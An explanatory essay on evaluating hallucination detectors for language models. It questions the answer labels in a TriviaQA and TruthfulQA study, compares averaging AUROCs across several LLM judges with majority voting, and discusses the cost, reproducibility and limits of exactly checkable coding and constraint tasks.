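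They may be right about the rule, but the comparison doesn't show it. The 30% figure comes from multiple-choice tests, in which the model picks the true option, while their models wrote free answers. When Valjakka and colleagues had a person grade free answers to TruthfulQA questions, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got about 69% right, so about 60% is unsurprising for a 3-billion-parameter model. Many labels can still be wrong when the total is plausible, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out.

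The detectors might also have failed, since those that look for disagreement between samples miss a misconception that the model repeats in every one. Ielanskyi and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of their overall results because they weren't sure what kind of uncertainty its errors reflect. Having people grade 100 of the answers would show how much of the problem comes from the labels.

#### The TriviaQA figures

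The labels for TriviaQA look much more suspicious. Mittal and Mittal used exact match, then checked answers that failed it with a word-overlap F1 score. This marked 12 of Llama's 200 answers as correct (6.0%) and 5 of Qwen's 200 (2.5%). They attribute these figures to the models' small size.

Other models of similar size do far better on the same dataset. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods* reports 45% to 51% for Qwen3-4B. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025), which uses AlignScore for the labels, reports 51% for Gemma 3 4B and 69% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ielanskyi and colleagues, using several model judges, report 58% for Phi-3.5. The two audited models are a little smaller than these, and 4-bit compression usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but neither difference is likely to explain a drop from about 50% to 6% or less.

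The most likely cause is that the models answered in sentences. If the F1 rule requires a score of at least 0.5, a correct answer of four or more words fails when the reference is a single word. Llama 2 scored 0.6% under exact match on Natural Questions for much the same reason. A fault in the prompt or the code that extracts the answers could have the same effect.

If Qwen really got 40% of the questions right, 75 of the 195 answers labelled hallucinated would be correct. Even a perfect detector would then reach an AUROC of only about 0.81, assuming the labelling errors were unrelated to its score. All four detectors scored higher than that on Qwen, from 0.856 to 0.892, though three of the four intervals extend below 0.81. The scores may be higher because the five accepted answers were short, standard ones on which the model's samples also agreed. The TriviaQA results are therefore weak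 evidence that the detectors work or that the TruthfulQA labels are to blame.

Mittal and Mittal's main finding is that the ranking of the detectors reverses between the two models, with a Spearman correlation of −0.80. With only four detectors, random rankings would produce a correlation that low one time in six. Mittal and Mittal warn that the intervals are wide because there are so few correct answers. Reading 50 of the rejected TriviaQA answers would take less than an hour and probably settle whether the 6.0% is real.

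### Averaging over several judges

Judges disagree with one another, so Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several. Each judge labels every answer. The researcher then computes the detector's AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averages the AUROCs.

Averaging the labels first is a different calculation. In the invented example below, three judges each make one mistake. H means hallucinated and C means correct.

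| Detector score | Truth | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | H | C | H | H | H |
| 3 | H | H | H | C | H |
| 2 | C | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | C | H | C | C |

The detector ranks the four answers perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.67 with either of the first two judges' labels and 1 with the third's, so the average is 0.78. The majority vote removes all three mistakes and gives an AUROC of 1, but only because the judges err on different answers.

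It therefore makes sense to use the majority vote for the main result and the separate AUROCs to show how much the choice of judge matters, although Ielanskyi and colleagues prefer the average. Every judge should first pass the comparison with human labels, because one that follows the wrong rule would skew the average.

Ielanskyi and colleagues found that using four judges halves the spread of the AUROC, which follows from their method. They collected 14 sets of labels, drew from the 14 resulting AUROCs at random with replacement, and averaged the draws. The spread of an average of independent draws is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so four draws halve it. The result is correct, but it only measures how much the average differs from the mean of these 14 AUROCs, and that mean could be wrong.

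In the same study, changing the prompt had a large effect on the labels, but changing the sampling temperature had little effect. Four judges from different model families, with differently worded prompts, should therefore be more useful than four runs of one judge.

Disagreement among judges can also reveal faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious faults. One asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "wild cat". Another asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, and its reference answers include aliases for Sutherland, a district in Scotland, alongside the actor's surname.

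### Cost and repeatability

All the LLM judge labels in Ielanskyi and colleagues' experiments cost about $40, because each label needs only a short prompt and two or three tokens of output. Human grading usually costs more. If two people each grade the same 200 answers at one minute per answer, they need nearly seven hours in total.

String measures are still clearly easier to reproduce. Anyone with the answers and the code can regenerate exact match or ROUGE-L labels years later. Ielanskyi and colleagues ran their judges through an online service without a fixed random seed, so a second run would probably change some labels. The provider can also update or withdraw the model. An open model with fixed weights avoids this dependence on a provider, and so does AlignScore, which is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card.

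A paper that uses a judge should report the exact model version, the full prompt, the temperature and the date. It should also publish the answers with their labels and detector scores, so that other researchers can recompute every AUROC without calling the judge, or relabel the answers with a better one. String-based labels take almost no effort to add, and they give later readers a fixed point of comparison even when the main results rely on the judge.

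### Tasks with checkable answers

A benchmark can avoid most of these problems by using tasks that a program can grade exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues use two such tasks. BigCodeBench contains Python programming problems, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes all the tests. COLLIE asks for text that meets stated constraints, which a program can verify. Grading these tasks doesn't require a threshold, and it doesn't mark a solution wrong just because it is long.

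COLLIE also shows a limit of comparing texts with a reference, since two texts can meet the same constraints and have nothing else in common. Most of the model judges did poorly on it, and only the largest, with a specially adapted prompt, ranked the detectors somewhat as the exact check did. *OpenHalDet* uses a model judge to label even its code and mathematics datasets, so that all its labels are comparable, but for code, running the tests would be better.

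The checks have to test whether an answer is actually correct. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in code completion, started with about 40,000 pairs of correct and hallucinated code, with the hallucinated code written by a language model. Some of that code may have been valid, and a judge that correctly accepted it would have been marked wrong. *Delulu* therefore ran the code and had experts review it before finalising the benchmark. Even then, incorrect code can pass a weak set of tests.

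The main limitation of exact tasks is that a wrong answer may not involve a false fact. Code, for example, may fail its tests because of a slip in logic. Detectors also rank differently on code than on questions. EigenScore did well on the longer outputs of code generation but reached the top three on question answering in only one case in eight. Exact tasks are a good addition to a benchmark of factual questions, but someone who wants to detect false facts still needs the factual questions and a graded sample of the answers.
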